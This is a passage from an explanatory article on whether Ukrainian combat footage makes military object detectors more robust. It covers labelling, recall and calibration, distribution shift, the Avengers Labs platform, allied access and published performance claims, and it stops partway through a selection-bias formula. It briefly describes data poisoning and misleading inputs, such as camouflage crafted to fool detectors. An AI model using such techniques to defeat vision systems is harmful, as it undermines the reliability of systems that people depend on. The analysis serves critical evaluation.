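# Training data and the reliability of military AI built on battlefield data

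## What battlefield data are and how military AI learns from them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find vehicles in drone video, steer drones in the final part of an attack, recognise aircraft by their sound and sort intercepted messages. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. The examples therefore limit what the program can do. A model trained on pictures of parked tanks in summer may miss a tank under a camouflage net in January. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, drones and other sensors have recorded enormous amounts of combat, and armed forces and their suppliers now train models on the recordings. Many of them expect these models to be more reliable in war than models trained on peacetime footage. Whether they are right depends on what the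 recordings contain, who labelled them and how well, and how closely the recordings resemble the combat in which the models will be used.

*Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence* (Kot, Burling Nebe and Taddeo, 2025) defines battlefield data as "data collected within, or about, battlespace activities, conditions, and adversarial operations". This includes data on terrain and weather, the locations and movements of combatants, non-combatants, electronic warfare (the jamming and deception of radio signals), logistics, infrastructure and equipment performance. The paper uses "defence data" as the wider term for all data related to defence activities, so a ministry's payroll records would be defence data but not battlefield data. Because the definition includes data "about" the battlespace, a list of struck buildings that an analyst compiles far from the front is battlefield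 data, as is the video of the strike.

A company that operates drones in a war zone, for example, routinely logs every flight. When the enemy jams a drone's radio link, the log records the interruption, and developers can study that record to build a drone that copes better with jamming. Much battlefield data is similarly a by-product of some other task. This matters when developers train a model on the data, because nobody designed it as a sample of anything.

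Training data are the examples from which a model learns. Operational data are the inputs a fielded system processes while in use, such as a live video feed, a map or a database of targets. A frame of drone video is operational data while the software on the drone processes it, and it can become training data later if somebody saves it, labels it and adds it to a collection. A gap in the training data affects the model until someone retrains it, whereas a dirty lens or an outdated database entry can make a sound model produce a wrong result. When UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, announced a report by Arthur Holland Michel, it warned that harsh and adversarial conditions make suitable data hard to collect in conflict, and concluded that autonomous systems will not always perform in real use as they did in testing.

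### From a drone's camera to a fielded model

Ukraine's Avengers project is the best-documented example of the whole path. It began in 2022 as a group of volunteers and later became a team within Delta, the defence ministry's software for plotting reported enemy positions on a shared digital map. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews and describes how the team worked.

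The team began by gathering footage from fixed roadside cameras, because Russian columns were moving along Ukrainian highways, and trained models to recognise the equipment in it. When Russian forces withdrew from the north, the columns disappeared from the roads, and the footage and models lost much of their use. The team then turned to drone video, in which the angle, resolution and apparent size of a vehicle vary from clip to clip.

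Someone then has to choose which frames to use, because video at 30 frames a second yields 1,800 pictures a minute, most of them nearly identical. In *The Battle with Data*, an introduction to the subject by a US Marine officer, Whitty (2022) warns that too many similar examples can "overfit" a model, so that it matches those examples too closely and misclassifies new ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) names four properties that a dataset for safety-critical use should have. It should be complete (covering all the conditions in which the system is meant to work), relevant (containing nothing from outside those conditions), accurate (not distorted by collection or processing) and balanced (containing a mix of cases that suits the purpose). Combat footage does not automatically have these properties, because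 drones film where crews send them, on days when they can fly.

To label a frame for training, a person draws a box round each object and assigns it a class, such as "tank" or "artillery". The work is slow, and the Ukrainian ministry did not have the staff for it, so volunteers and private companies did much of it. To keep labels consistent, the Avengers team wrote standards covering areas including resolution, season and metadata. Whitty points out that labelled military images are scarce in most countries. A developer can find thousands or even millions of labelled pictures of birds or stop signs, but no such supply exists for military sensor data. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that the Ukrainian collection held 5 million annotated frames by 2026.

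In training, a neural network (a formula with a very large number of adjustable values) processes a labelled frame and produces its own boxes and classes. The training program measures the error between this output and the label, then adjusts the values slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times. The program compares the output only with the label, so if an annotator has marked a truck as a rocket launcher, training pushes the network towards the same mistake. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers prefer several small models, each for one kind of footage, to a single large one. The small models proved more accurate on drone video and also run on the cheap chips that an expendable drone can carry.

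A model should be tested on images that were not used to train it. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes the common practice of splitting one dataset at random into a training part and a testing part. This is a weak check for video, because two frames a fraction of a second apart can end up in different parts. Even a split that avoids this tests the model only on the conditions in the dataset. The Avengers team built a more demanding test, a separate validation set that shares no content with the main dataset. For a model that detects a particular Russian tank, the validation set includes the tank in other colours, under camouflage, hidden in bushes and behind an anti-drone net.

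Ukrainian firms sell the finished software in a module about the size of a bar of soap, which contains a small computer and often a camera, and fits many types of drone. One maker, ZIR System, needs several weeks to a month to fit its module to a new type of drone, because every design requires manual adjustment. A new mounting angle or lens also changes the images the model receives.

The drones then bring back new footage and the cycle starts again. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence keeps training the Avengers model on new data, according to its *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, and CSIS reports frequent retraining across the industry as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage. Whitty adds that whoever retrains a model should compare its scores with the old version's before anyone relies on it. This check is easy to skip in wartime, but a drop in scores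 may mean that something has gone wrong with the data.

### What a detector puts out, and how testers score it

An object detector is a model that finds objects in an image. For each one, it outputs the corners of a box, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It usually produces many more boxes than there are objects, most with low scores, so developers set a threshold and the software discards any box that scores below it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also causes the software to miss more real targets.

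Testers judge whether a predicted box is correct by dividing the area it shares with a human annotator's box by the total area the two boxes cover. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) gives 0.5 and 0.75 as the usual pass marks for this ratio. The lower mark is lenient because a box of exactly the right size passes even if a third of it lies off the target.

Accuracy is the share of all cases in which the model gave the right answer. It suits a model that must choose one class for each picture, but it is less suitable for a detector, because an image contains countless places where there is nothing to find. Testers of detectors therefore report recall, the share of real objects that the detector found, and precision, the share of its boxes that were right. If footage contains 100 enemy vehicles, a detector that draws 80 boxes, 70 of them correct, has a recall of 70%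 and a precision of 87.5%. One that draws 700 boxes, again with 70 correct, has the same recall but a precision of 10%, and its operators would soon stop using it. The Ukrainian ministry's statement that its system "detects 70% of all enemy targets" is a recall figure, and the ministry published no false-alarm rate with it. The total number of targets is also uncertain, since testers can count only those that somebody eventually found.

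Precision and recall both change with the threshold, so researchers often plot one against the other at every threshold and report the area under the curve, called average precision. This helps compare models, but a drone uses one threshold, and average precision does not show how many targets the drone will miss at that threshold.

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) defines a detector as calibrated when its confidence matches its actual chance of being right, so that boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. The standard measure groups the boxes by score, finds the gap between each group's mean score and the share of its boxes that were correct, and averages those gaps. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force told Defense One about an experimental target recogniser, an early military example with a very large gap (*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought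 It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The model had learned from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, with a confidence of 90%.

A detector can be perfectly calibrated on the boxes it draws and still miss half the vehicles in the field because, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, a missed object has no score. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes earlier experiments on street scenes in which adjusting the scores corrected much of the miscalibration in fog, but the boxes still fitted the objects worse than in clear air. The developers had set their thresholds on data like the training data, which does not guarantee any particular miss rate once conditions change.

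An object's size in the image also matters, which is a problem for drones because a vehicle a kilometre away may fill only a few pixels. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) examined 56,630 boxes from detectors that search for objects by verbal description. Scores were too low for objects of every size, by 0.205 for large ones and by 0.384 for small ones. A single threshold would therefore be more likely to discard a correct small box than a correct large one. Raising the scores of small objects improved calibration but let in more false alarms, and average precision fell from 0.500 to 0.476. The paper did not test military models, and its exact figures will not carry over to them.

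### Robustness and reliability

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) describes robustness as how well a model maintains its performance when conditions change or when someone has crafted an input to confuse it. Its examples of poor robustness are a target recogniser that excels in clear weather but fails in fog, and a vision model that learned mostly from desert terrain and struggles in jungle. Robustness in this sense is a property of the model, and testers can measure it by comparing scores across conditions.

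Reliability is how consistently a whole system, including its sensors, databases and users, does its job under the conditions of use. Browne and Bailey include operator readiness in their criteria for fielding a system, because people may follow a machine blindly or ignore it. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, likewise recommends that designers fit the entire human-machine system to its environment rather than optimise the model alone. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke with Military Times leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator, so the reliability of their weapons depends partly on whether a tired person with a poor picture notices the model's mistakes.

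A system can be robust or reliable without being both. A detector that works well in snow is still part of an unreliable system if its findings go into a database that nobody keeps up to date. A brittle detector may be reliable for a crew that uses it only on clear days over familiar ground. According to Kot and colleagues, a robust model is harder to manipulate and its output is more predictable, which makes it more reliable and easier to control. This holds as long as the rest of the system is sound, because robustness removes only one cause of failure.

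### How the data in use come to differ from the training data

Developers often assume that training, test and operational data all come from one statistical distribution. Hodge and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption, and they call its failure distribution shift. To describe the forms of shift, they write x for the input, here the pixels of a frame, and y for the label, here the type of object. Then p(x) is how often each kind of frame occurs, p(y) is how often each type of object occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability of each label for a given frame.

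**Changed inputs.** In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a tank may look different in new images but should still be labelled a tank. The move from roadside cameras to drones and the Air Force's change of sensor and angle were both shifts of this kind. Hodge and colleagues mention other causes, such as blurred cameras, sensor mountings that degrade and vibrate, and more rain or fog than the designers had allowed for. The mismatch can also exist from the first day of use, because some conditions were too dangerous or too expensive to record.

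**Label shift** is a change in how often each class appears, p(y), while each class looks the same as before. It can sharply lower precision even if the model recognises every class as well as before. Suppose that a model correctly identifies 90% of tanks and mistakes 5% of trucks for tanks. Among 1,000 tanks and 1,000 trucks, it reports 950 tanks, of which 900 are real, a precision of about 95%. If the enemy later holds back its armour, leaving 100 tanks among 1,900 trucks, the model reports 185 tanks, of which only 90 are real, a precision of about 49%. In the extreme case, a class appears that was absent from the training data. The team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound, told CSIS that it needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type to retrain its model.

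**Changed meaning of a class.** In concept shift, the pictures stay the same but their correct labels change. Colijn and Podar cite new legal definitions and changes of military uniform that disrupt the classification of combatants. Captured equipment is perhaps the clearest example. A vehicle type that only the enemy drove last year may have a friendly crew today and look the same. Adding more of last year's footage would make the problem worse unless someone relabels it, because its labels are now wrong. Often the pictures change too, as when an army adopts a new uniform, which changes both how its soldiers look and what the old pictures mean.

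For changed inputs, simple arithmetic shows how far a headline score can move. If testers sort their images by condition, overall accuracy is a weighted average:

A = Σ w_c × a_c

Here w_c is the share of images in condition c, and a_c is the model's accuracy in that condition. For example, a hypothetical model that is 90% accurate in clear weather and 30% accurate in snow scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.87, or 87%, on a test set in which 5% of the images show snow. If a unit then uses the same model in a winter when 60% of the images show snow, its accuracy falls to 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.54, or 54%. Each additional percentage point of snow images lowers accuracy by 0.6 of a percentage point, which a buyer could not work out from the 87% figure alone.

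A buyer who also had the two separate accuracies could have roughly predicted the drop. In a test set of 1,000 images, only 50 would have shown snow, so the 30% accuracy on snow would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The winter forecast would then range from about 46% to 62%. The formula also works only if accuracy within each condition stays the same. Wet snow on a thermal camera and dry snow on a daylight camera may need separate accuracy figures, and no figure exists for a condition that nobody tested.

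Unlike the weather, an enemy looks for a model's weak points. If Russian crews learn that a detector fails on vehicles under nets, they can put nets on all of them, and the detector's overall accuracy then falls to its accuracy on netted vehicles. Whitty distinguishes between data poisoning, in which an enemy tampers with the data before the model learns from them, and showing misleading inputs to a finished model, as researchers did when they put stickers on a stop sign and a vision system misread it. Camouflage that makes a vehicle look different in battle from how it looked in training is an attack of the second kind. A tank under fresh snow and a tank under a white sheet may be hard to tell apart in a single frame, but testers have to treat them differently because the enemy controls the sheet. An average over the expected winter is a fair guide to how the model will perform in snow,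 but to account for the sheet, testers need its score in the worst condition the enemy can create, and they need to measure that again whenever the enemy tries something new.

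## The case that combat data make military AI more robust

People who favour combat data argue that a model copes best with conditions like those in its training data, and that some of the conditions that matter most in war occur nowhere else. For example, developers can film tanks in snow on a training ground, but they can film an enemy's newest camouflage only after the enemy has used it in war.

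Kot and colleagues argue in general terms that combat data make military AI more robust, to support their view that defence ministries should manage battlefield data themselves. The practical example is Ukraine, whose defence ministry has built a platform where companies train models on combat footage. The ministry has begun to open the platform to allies and reports good results from it.

### From harsh conditions to a controllable weapon

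The argument begins by contrasting battle with the controlled, often digital settings where companies develop most commercial AI, such as social media, finance, medicine and games. Kot and colleagues call battle environments harsh, adversarial, complex and variable, and each of these qualities can cause a different kind of error. Smoke, cold and vibration degrade the images. Some of the people being filmed are trying to make the system fail. Terrain, weather and vehicles combine in more ways than a designer would think to stage.

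The paper bases this description on *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), the UNIDIR report on data problems in autonomous systems, which draws a gloomier conclusion from the same conditions. They make data hard to collect, and they also expose autonomous systems to failures that the report calls "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Ukraine's collection of labelled combat footage did not yet exist in 2021. A country that has obtained millions of frames has overcome much of the difficulty of collecting combat data. Its systems can still fail in unforeseeable ways, because the footage contains only what has already happened.

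The argument's central claim is that combat data expose a model to battlefield conditions before anyone relies on it. If every tank in the training images stands in the open, a network can reach a low training error by relying on the outline of the turret and barrel. Images in which branches or a welded cage hide that outline push the network towards other features, such as the tracks or the heat of the engine. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that Russian crews at the front add cages, improvised armour and camouflage structures to their vehicles, and that a model trained on older images may no longer recognise the tank underneath.

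*How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, an article from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, lists things that simulation cannot teach, including how explosions look on a thermal camera, how drones behave under jamming and how air defences react under pressure. Ukraine's footage also shows soldiers jumping aside and drivers swerving as a drone closes in. Actors on a training ground could imitate this, but they would have to guess what a frightened driver does.

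The previous section's hypothetical model illustrates the gain that supporters hope for. It was right on 90% of clear images and 30% of snowy ones, so it scored 87% on a test set with 5% snow and 54% in a winter with 60% snow. Suppose that its developers add snowy combat footage to the training data, and that accuracy rises to 75% in snow but slips to 88% in clear weather. The new model still scores 87% on the old test set (0.95 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.87), but its score in the snowy winter rises from 54% to 80% (0.40 × 0.88 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.80). Somebody who judged combat data only by accuracy on the old test set could therefore miss a large gain in robustness.

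Kot and colleagues do not provide the empirical evidence needed to show that combat footage has an effect of this size. Their introduction states without a citation that developing AI on such complex and variable data improves its robustness. Later they call operationally relevant battlefield data crucial to robustness and cite *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (2022), a report that Taddeo co-wrote. They analysed no dataset and based their recommendations on policy documents, existing data systems and ethical theory because, they explain, comprehensive empirical data remain classified or otherwise unavailable to academic researchers.

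Kot and colleagues then argue that robustness makes a model more predictable and easier to control. An officer can plan around a detector known to work about as well in fog as in sunshine, but has to guess if it sometimes fails in fog. They support this step with a 2019 article, again co-written by Taddeo, on AI in cybersecurity, a neighbouring field. In their introduction, they suggest that training on combat data "may even foster better human control", but by the middle of the paper they state without qualification that a robust model is more controllable. The cautious version is easier to defend. A model that is right 80% of the time in all weathers is predictable on average, but its operator cannot tell which fifth of its answers are wrong unless its confidence scores are well calibrated.

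The paper then adds an ethical claim. The United States, Britain and NATO have all adopted robustness as a principle for military AI, and Kot and colleagues conclude that a defence organisation committed to the principle is also committed to using battlefield data in development. This follows only if the data do improve robustness, which is the step for which the paper offers the least evidence.

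The paper's remaining premise is that developers achieve robustness best with large datasets, so someone has to gather battlefield data at scale. The paper also warns that scaling up without safeguarding quality makes the data less valuable for AI. It does not estimate how much data is enough, or how much a second million frames would add to the first.

In the same passage, Kot and colleagues propose that defence organisations make battlefield data available to all relevant contractors and require its use in testing before they adopt a system. This proposal is better supported than the claim about training, and the case for testing does not depend on that claim. Even if training on combat footage did not improve a model, a test on that footage could still reveal that the model misses vehicles under nets or fails on thermal video, and a buyer could then reject it.

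### Flight logs from jammed drones

The paper's main example uses flight logs instead of images. A drone company's routine logs record enemy jamming, and Kot and colleagues say that developers with data on jammed flights can keep improving their drones until they can also operate in "other challenging, adversarial environments". They don't name the company or give figures comparing drones before and after such an improvement. Their source is a 2023 *Wired* article about the demand for Ukraine's battlefield data.

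In this example, the engineers may be the only ones learning from the data. An engineer who sees from a log that the signal fails at the same point on every flight could write an ordinary rule, such as having the drone hold its course for ten seconds after losing the link. This would make the drone more robust without any model being trained. A developer could instead use thousands of logs to train a model to recognise when jamming starts, which is closer to the paper's claim about AI. Both uses are good reasons to keep the logs, but success with the rule would not be evidence that training on combat data makes models robust.

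A more robust image detector makes a drone harder to jam. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes two common uses for models trained on its footage. In one, an operator picks a target and the drone corrects its own path during the final stage of the attack. In the other, the drone enters an assigned area and looks for targets by itself. A drone that is steering by its camera does not need the radio link at that moment, so jamming the link does not stop it. A hit then depends on whether the detector can keep track of a vehicle that drives behind trees or into smoke. Developers could measure the effect of a more robust detector by comparing the number of hits under jamming with different models.

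### What Ukraine collects

Ukraine has several overlapping collections of combat data. The main source is Delta, in which a tool called Vezha marks enemy targets in drone video. According to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, Ukraine also gathers large amounts of information from acoustic sensors and electronic-warfare equipment. The article contrasts these data with the satellite images, terrain footage and mock-up targets that Western developers use. Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in Ukrainian defence companies, told the outlet that Ukraine's advantage lies in constant updating.

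The team behind Delta built Avengers Labs, the platform on which companies train their models. Its labelled frames show tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and aerial targets, including reconnaissance drones and the Iranian-designed Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Most of the data come from Delta. Thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors supply the platform, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. Volunteers and private companies did much of the labelling.

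Labels let a developer select only the data a task requires. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that helped to develop Ukraine's drones, told CEPA that a company building an interceptor needs thousands of examples of Shaheds from different angles, not pictures of tanks or trenches. An AI developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who uses the name Jack, told Euromaidan Press that detecting a Shahed at long range and tracking a small quadcopter at 200 metres each need their own training and evaluation, as do night thermal and daylight video. Combat data may therefore make a model robust at one of these tasks without improving it at another.

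The Brave1 Dataroom serves the makers of interceptors. Brave1, a government-backed cluster of defence-technology companies, created it with the American software company Palantir, Gosselin-Malo (2026) reported in January in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*. By then, Russia could build more than 400 Shahed-type drones a day, by the Ukrainian commander Oleksandr Syrskyi's estimate, and planned to reach 1,000. Ukraine wants interceptors that can find and attack these drones with little human help. The Dataroom's datasets cover different types of target, weather, times of day and sensors, according to the Odessa Journal. This variety is useful for robustness if the records also state the conditions, because developers can then measure performance in each condition separately.

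OCHI is an older, non-profit system that brings together video from Ukrainian drone crews. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had gathered two million hours of footage since 2022, a figure that counts hours of video rather than labelled frames.

### Training on footage that developers cannot take away

Companies that use Avengers Labs submit code for training and validation, and the platform runs it on the stored frames. They "cannot copy or extract the data itself", Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, told UNITED24 Media. According to *Шесть миллионов кадров* (2026), an article in the pro-Kremlin outlet Ukraina.ru, they receive the trained network's weights, which are the values adjusted during training.

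24tv.ua's *Понад 5 мільйонів бойових відео для навчання ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times report, adds that the platform runs on encrypted cloud servers outside Ukraine. Once a model has passed its checks, engineers load it onto the drone's computer. The operator then selects a type of target on a simple panel, such as armour or personnel, and the drone guides itself in the final approach even if jamming has cut the radio link.

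The ministry screens the companies as well as the code. An applicant must not have owners or managers with ties to Russia, own a business there, be under international or Ukrainian sanctions, or operate in occupied territory. A cabinet resolution of March 2026 contains the full terms.

These rules protect sensitive information. A second National Guard developer, known as Walrus, told Euromaidan Press that training images can contain highly sensitive details about areas of operation, tactics and targeting. Without rules like these, Ukraine would probably share much less. But they also make robustness harder for outsiders to judge. If a company's model scores poorly on thermal video and the company cannot look at the frames, it will struggle to tell whether the model is weak, the labels are wrong or the camera was faulty. It also cannot easily check how many frames show snow or smoke unless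 the platform reports this.

### Allies, a private library and Russia

In January 2026, shortly after becoming Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov announced that allies would be able to train models on combat data (Hunder, *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*, 2026). The cabinet then adopted a resolution creating this cooperation, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026). Fedorov presented it on 12 March. He intended allies to get access to data they cannot collect and Ukraine to get better models sooner (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*).

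President Zelenskyy dismissed Fedorov as defence minister in July, after six months in the post (Livingstone, 2026, *Fedorov out as Ukraine's defense minister in major government shake-up*). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced on 19 August that parliament had approved Yevhen Khmara as minister. Khmara still held the post in November, when UA.News published *Ukraine Has Set Priorities for the Armed Forces' Armaments for 2027*.

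The programme survived the change, and on 24 August Zelenskyy and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement in Kyiv that gives British companies and researchers access to Avengers Labs. Both governments call Britain the first foreign partner, although Ukraine had announced a similar partnership with Germany in April (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that Kyiv had shared combat data with allies before but had never let a foreign country use the infrastructure on which it trains models, which may explain why they call Britain the first.

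On 25 September, Britain's defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, especially models that keep a drone working when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable. The companies will work inside the secure perimeter, like all other users. Ukraine anonymises the data and releases them after a delay, to protect soldiers who are still fighting. LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026) adds that each company must pass Ukrainian export controls, and that models for drone swarms are another priority. The delay is sensible, but it means foreign developers train on data from slightly earlier in the war. A later section examines how quickly such data age.

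Companies pay nothing for the data but must license any software they develop with it to Ukraine's army, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which also summarises the New York Times report.

British plans already go beyond drones over Ukraine. A defence source told Janes that Britain was considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions" (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). One pilot project combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that protects bases from protesters and spies. Another explores low-power AI chips. The cable project assumes that lessons from combat carry over to peacetime security, which is a stronger assumption than the drone projects make, because a British base is very different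 from a Ukrainian trench line.

Denmark has since joined Britain as a foreign partner, Ukraina.ru reported in late November from a NATO technology summit in Izmir.

Private companies hold combat footage too. The American data-labelling company Enabled Intelligence plans to use a library of Ukrainian drone video to train models for autonomous targeting and drone swarms, according to Hale (2026), *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*. Such a library could give developers who don't use Ukraine's platform another source of footage from the same war.

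Russia followed in October 2026, when its defence ministry announced a service that lets drone developers train neural networks on processed combat video. *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that more than 40 organisations had joined. The footage comes from first-person-view drones, which pilots fly using video from a nose camera, and from other multirotor and fixed-wing drones. That spring, two American analysts of the Russian military, Kateryna Stepanenko and Samuel Bendett, had told Euromaidan Press that Russia was behind Ukraine in organising its data. Stepanenko said that Russia lacked a system like Delta and that its reliance on Western servers had made it hard to store footage from every drone.

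Both armies have invested in such platforms, which shows that they expect combat data to help. They may be right, but each also has reason to copy the other whether or not the data make models more robust.

### How much footage there is

Published figures for the size of these collections differ widely, mainly because they cover different things and different dates. The largest is from Ritters (2026), *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, a report for the German broadcaster DW.

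| Date | Collection | Reported size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Ukraine's platform for partners | "Millions" of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights | Reuters |
| Spring 2026 | All Ukrainian drones | Over 9,000 in the air, recording many terabytes a day | Euromaidan Press |
| June 2026 | Ukraine's platform for partners | More than 2 million hours of video, with over 5 terabytes added daily | Ritters |
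| June 2026 | Enabled Intelligence's library | 500,000 hours of video | Hale |
| August 2026 | Avengers Labs | 5 million labelled frames | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence |
| September 2026 | Avengers Labs | More than 5 million labelled frames | Livingstone |
| November 2026 | Avengers Labs | 5 million and 6 million labelled frames, both in one article | Ukraina.ru |

DW may have attributed an old count of OCHI's archive to the ministry's new platform. Its figure matches the total that OCHI's founder gave in December 2024, including the conversion into 228 years, but the archive grows every day and should have been larger by June 2026. Some headlines also misreport Avengers Labs' five million frames as five million videos.

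At 30 frames a second, two million hours of video contain about 216 billion frames. Five million labelled frames would be roughly one in every 43,000, or about 46 hours of video at normal speed. Labelling so few can be reasonable, since a good selection leaves out near-duplicates. But an object detector trained in the usual way learns from the labelled frames, so their number is a much better guide to what Ukraine's models have learned than the two million hours.

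For robustness, the number of different encounters, places and conditions matters more than the number of frames. Readers can't judge that variety even from the total of five million frames, which would cover 100,000 encounters with vehicles if annotators took 50 frames from each, but only 10,000 if they took 500.

Developers who work with combat footage disagree about how much the volume of data matters. Walrus said that the hard part is getting enough properly labelled and cleaned data, and that the quality of data and labels matters far more than the quality of the model. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, credited his system's effectiveness to a large amount of data and consistent, high-quality training, and said that it had learned from "millions" of videos. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes drones that navigate by matching images of terrain, doubted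 that a team of engineers would know what to do with even "magical" data before somebody told them which problem to solve. All three sell or build such systems, and none of them gave Euromaidan Press a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

### What the claimed results measure

The best-known result is the ministry's claim of August 2026 that its automated system detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. This is a recall figure, published without a false-alarm rate or a baseline. Without knowing what share of the targets soldiers find in the same video, a reader can't tell whether the system detects more than they do or mainly saves labour. To judge the training data, a reader would also need the recall of a similar model trained without combat footage. The combat data would have added little if that model found 65% of the targets, but a great deal if it found 20%.

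The wording is unclear in other ways. "All enemy targets" presumably means those visible in the video. The ministry says that the system helps by day and by night but gives a single figure for both, which could hide a large difference between daylight and thermal cameras. Antoniuk reports a slightly different claim, that the systems help *identify* about 70% of targets. A system can be good at detecting vehicles but bad at identifying their type.

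A second claim concerns false alarms. The head of a company that developed a combat model on the platform said its rate of false signals during training was below 5%, according to Fakti.bg's account of a New York Times report. 24tv.ua, describing the same report, applies the figure to models on the platform in general. The, figure's meaning depends on what the 5% is a share of. Suppose that a drone records 10,000 frames, that 100 of them contain one vehicle each, and that the detector finds 70 of these vehicles. If fewer than 5% of its alarms are false, the operator sees at most three false alarms along with the 70 real ones. If the detector instead raises a false alarm on 5% of the empty frames, the operator sees 495 false alarms, and only about one alarm in eight is real.

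The 5% figure is also weak evidence of robustness because it describes results "during training." A model usually performs better on frames like those it learned from than on footage from a new sector of the front, and only the new footage would test its robustness. The 5% can't be combined with the ministry's 70% either, because the two figures come from different models and perhaps different tests.

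Other figures describe how much people use the systems. UNITED24 Media reported that Vezha was running on about 50,000 video streams while Fedorov was still minister. In August the ministry reported more than 100,000 streams a month. In March it said that Delta's new detection capability supported the targeting of more than 2,000 Russian assets a day, according to CEPA. By September more than 30 Ukrainian companies were training models on Avengers Labs, and three products made with it were in use at the front, LB.ua reported. Soldiers in a long war are unlikely to keep using equipment that does not work, so the three products are some evidence that the models are useful. They are weaker evidence that the combat footage made them useful, because better chips, skilled engineers or necessity might also explain it.

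Russia's defence ministry made an even vaguer claim, that its service lets the armed forces improve their "resilience and adaptability". Sputnik reported no test result to support this.

Many of those who make these claims stand to gain from them, since Ukraine's ministry wants partners and the companies want customers. Fedorov, who oversaw the development of Avengers Labs, has since created an investment fund that aims to bring a fully autonomous weapon to the battlefield next year, according to Fakti.bg. Its investors include Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, which helped build the Dataroom. People with a stake in the technology may well know it better than their critics, but that stake is a reason to ask them for figures that others can check.

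None of these results compares a model trained on combat data with one trained without them. To make that comparison, developers could train two copies of one network on the same number of labelled frames. One copy would learn only from staged, synthetic and peacetime images, while the other would have combat footage in place of some of them. Testers would then run both on combat footage recorded later, in places that appear in neither training set. They would set the thresholds so that both copies raised the same number of false alarms per hour, and compare recall separately for daylight images, thermal images, snow, smoke and camouflage.

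If the copy trained with combat footage did better in most of these conditions, and its scores varied less between them, the result would directly support the central step in Kot and colleagues' argument. If it did better only on vehicles and terrain that resembled its training frames, the data would have made it more accurate in those settings without making it much more robust. Avengers Labs is a good place to run the experiment because the ministry already holds the frames and trains models from many companies in one environment, and the Avengers team keeps a separate validation set with camouflaged and partly hidden vehicles. The ministry could publish the scores without releasing any images.

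## Three grounds for doubting that combat data are enough

Critics of combat data doubt that training on them helps enough for an army to rely on the resulting model, though few deny that it helps. Their objections concern what gets recorded in a war, how an enemy responds to a model, and how much of a war any dataset can cover. These objections rest mostly on general argument, as does the case for relying on combat data, and some of the best support for them comes from people who want armies to use more combat data.

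### One war is a narrow sample

Drone crews record combat footage while doing another job. They fly where commanders expect to find the enemy, and they follow a tank for minutes but pass over an empty field in seconds. They also have more reason to save a clip of a successful strike than one of a drone hitting a tree.

Jamming also removes cases from the data. Electronic warfare and other countermeasures defeat a large share of drone missions in the war, according to *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026). An attack drone does not come back, so its video usually survives only if the radio link carried it to the ground, and the recording stops when jamming cuts that link.

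Statisticians call this selection bias. If every flight that leaves usable footage leaves the same amount, the share of a collection that comes from condition c is:

s_c = (w_c × r_c) / Σ (w_k × r_k)

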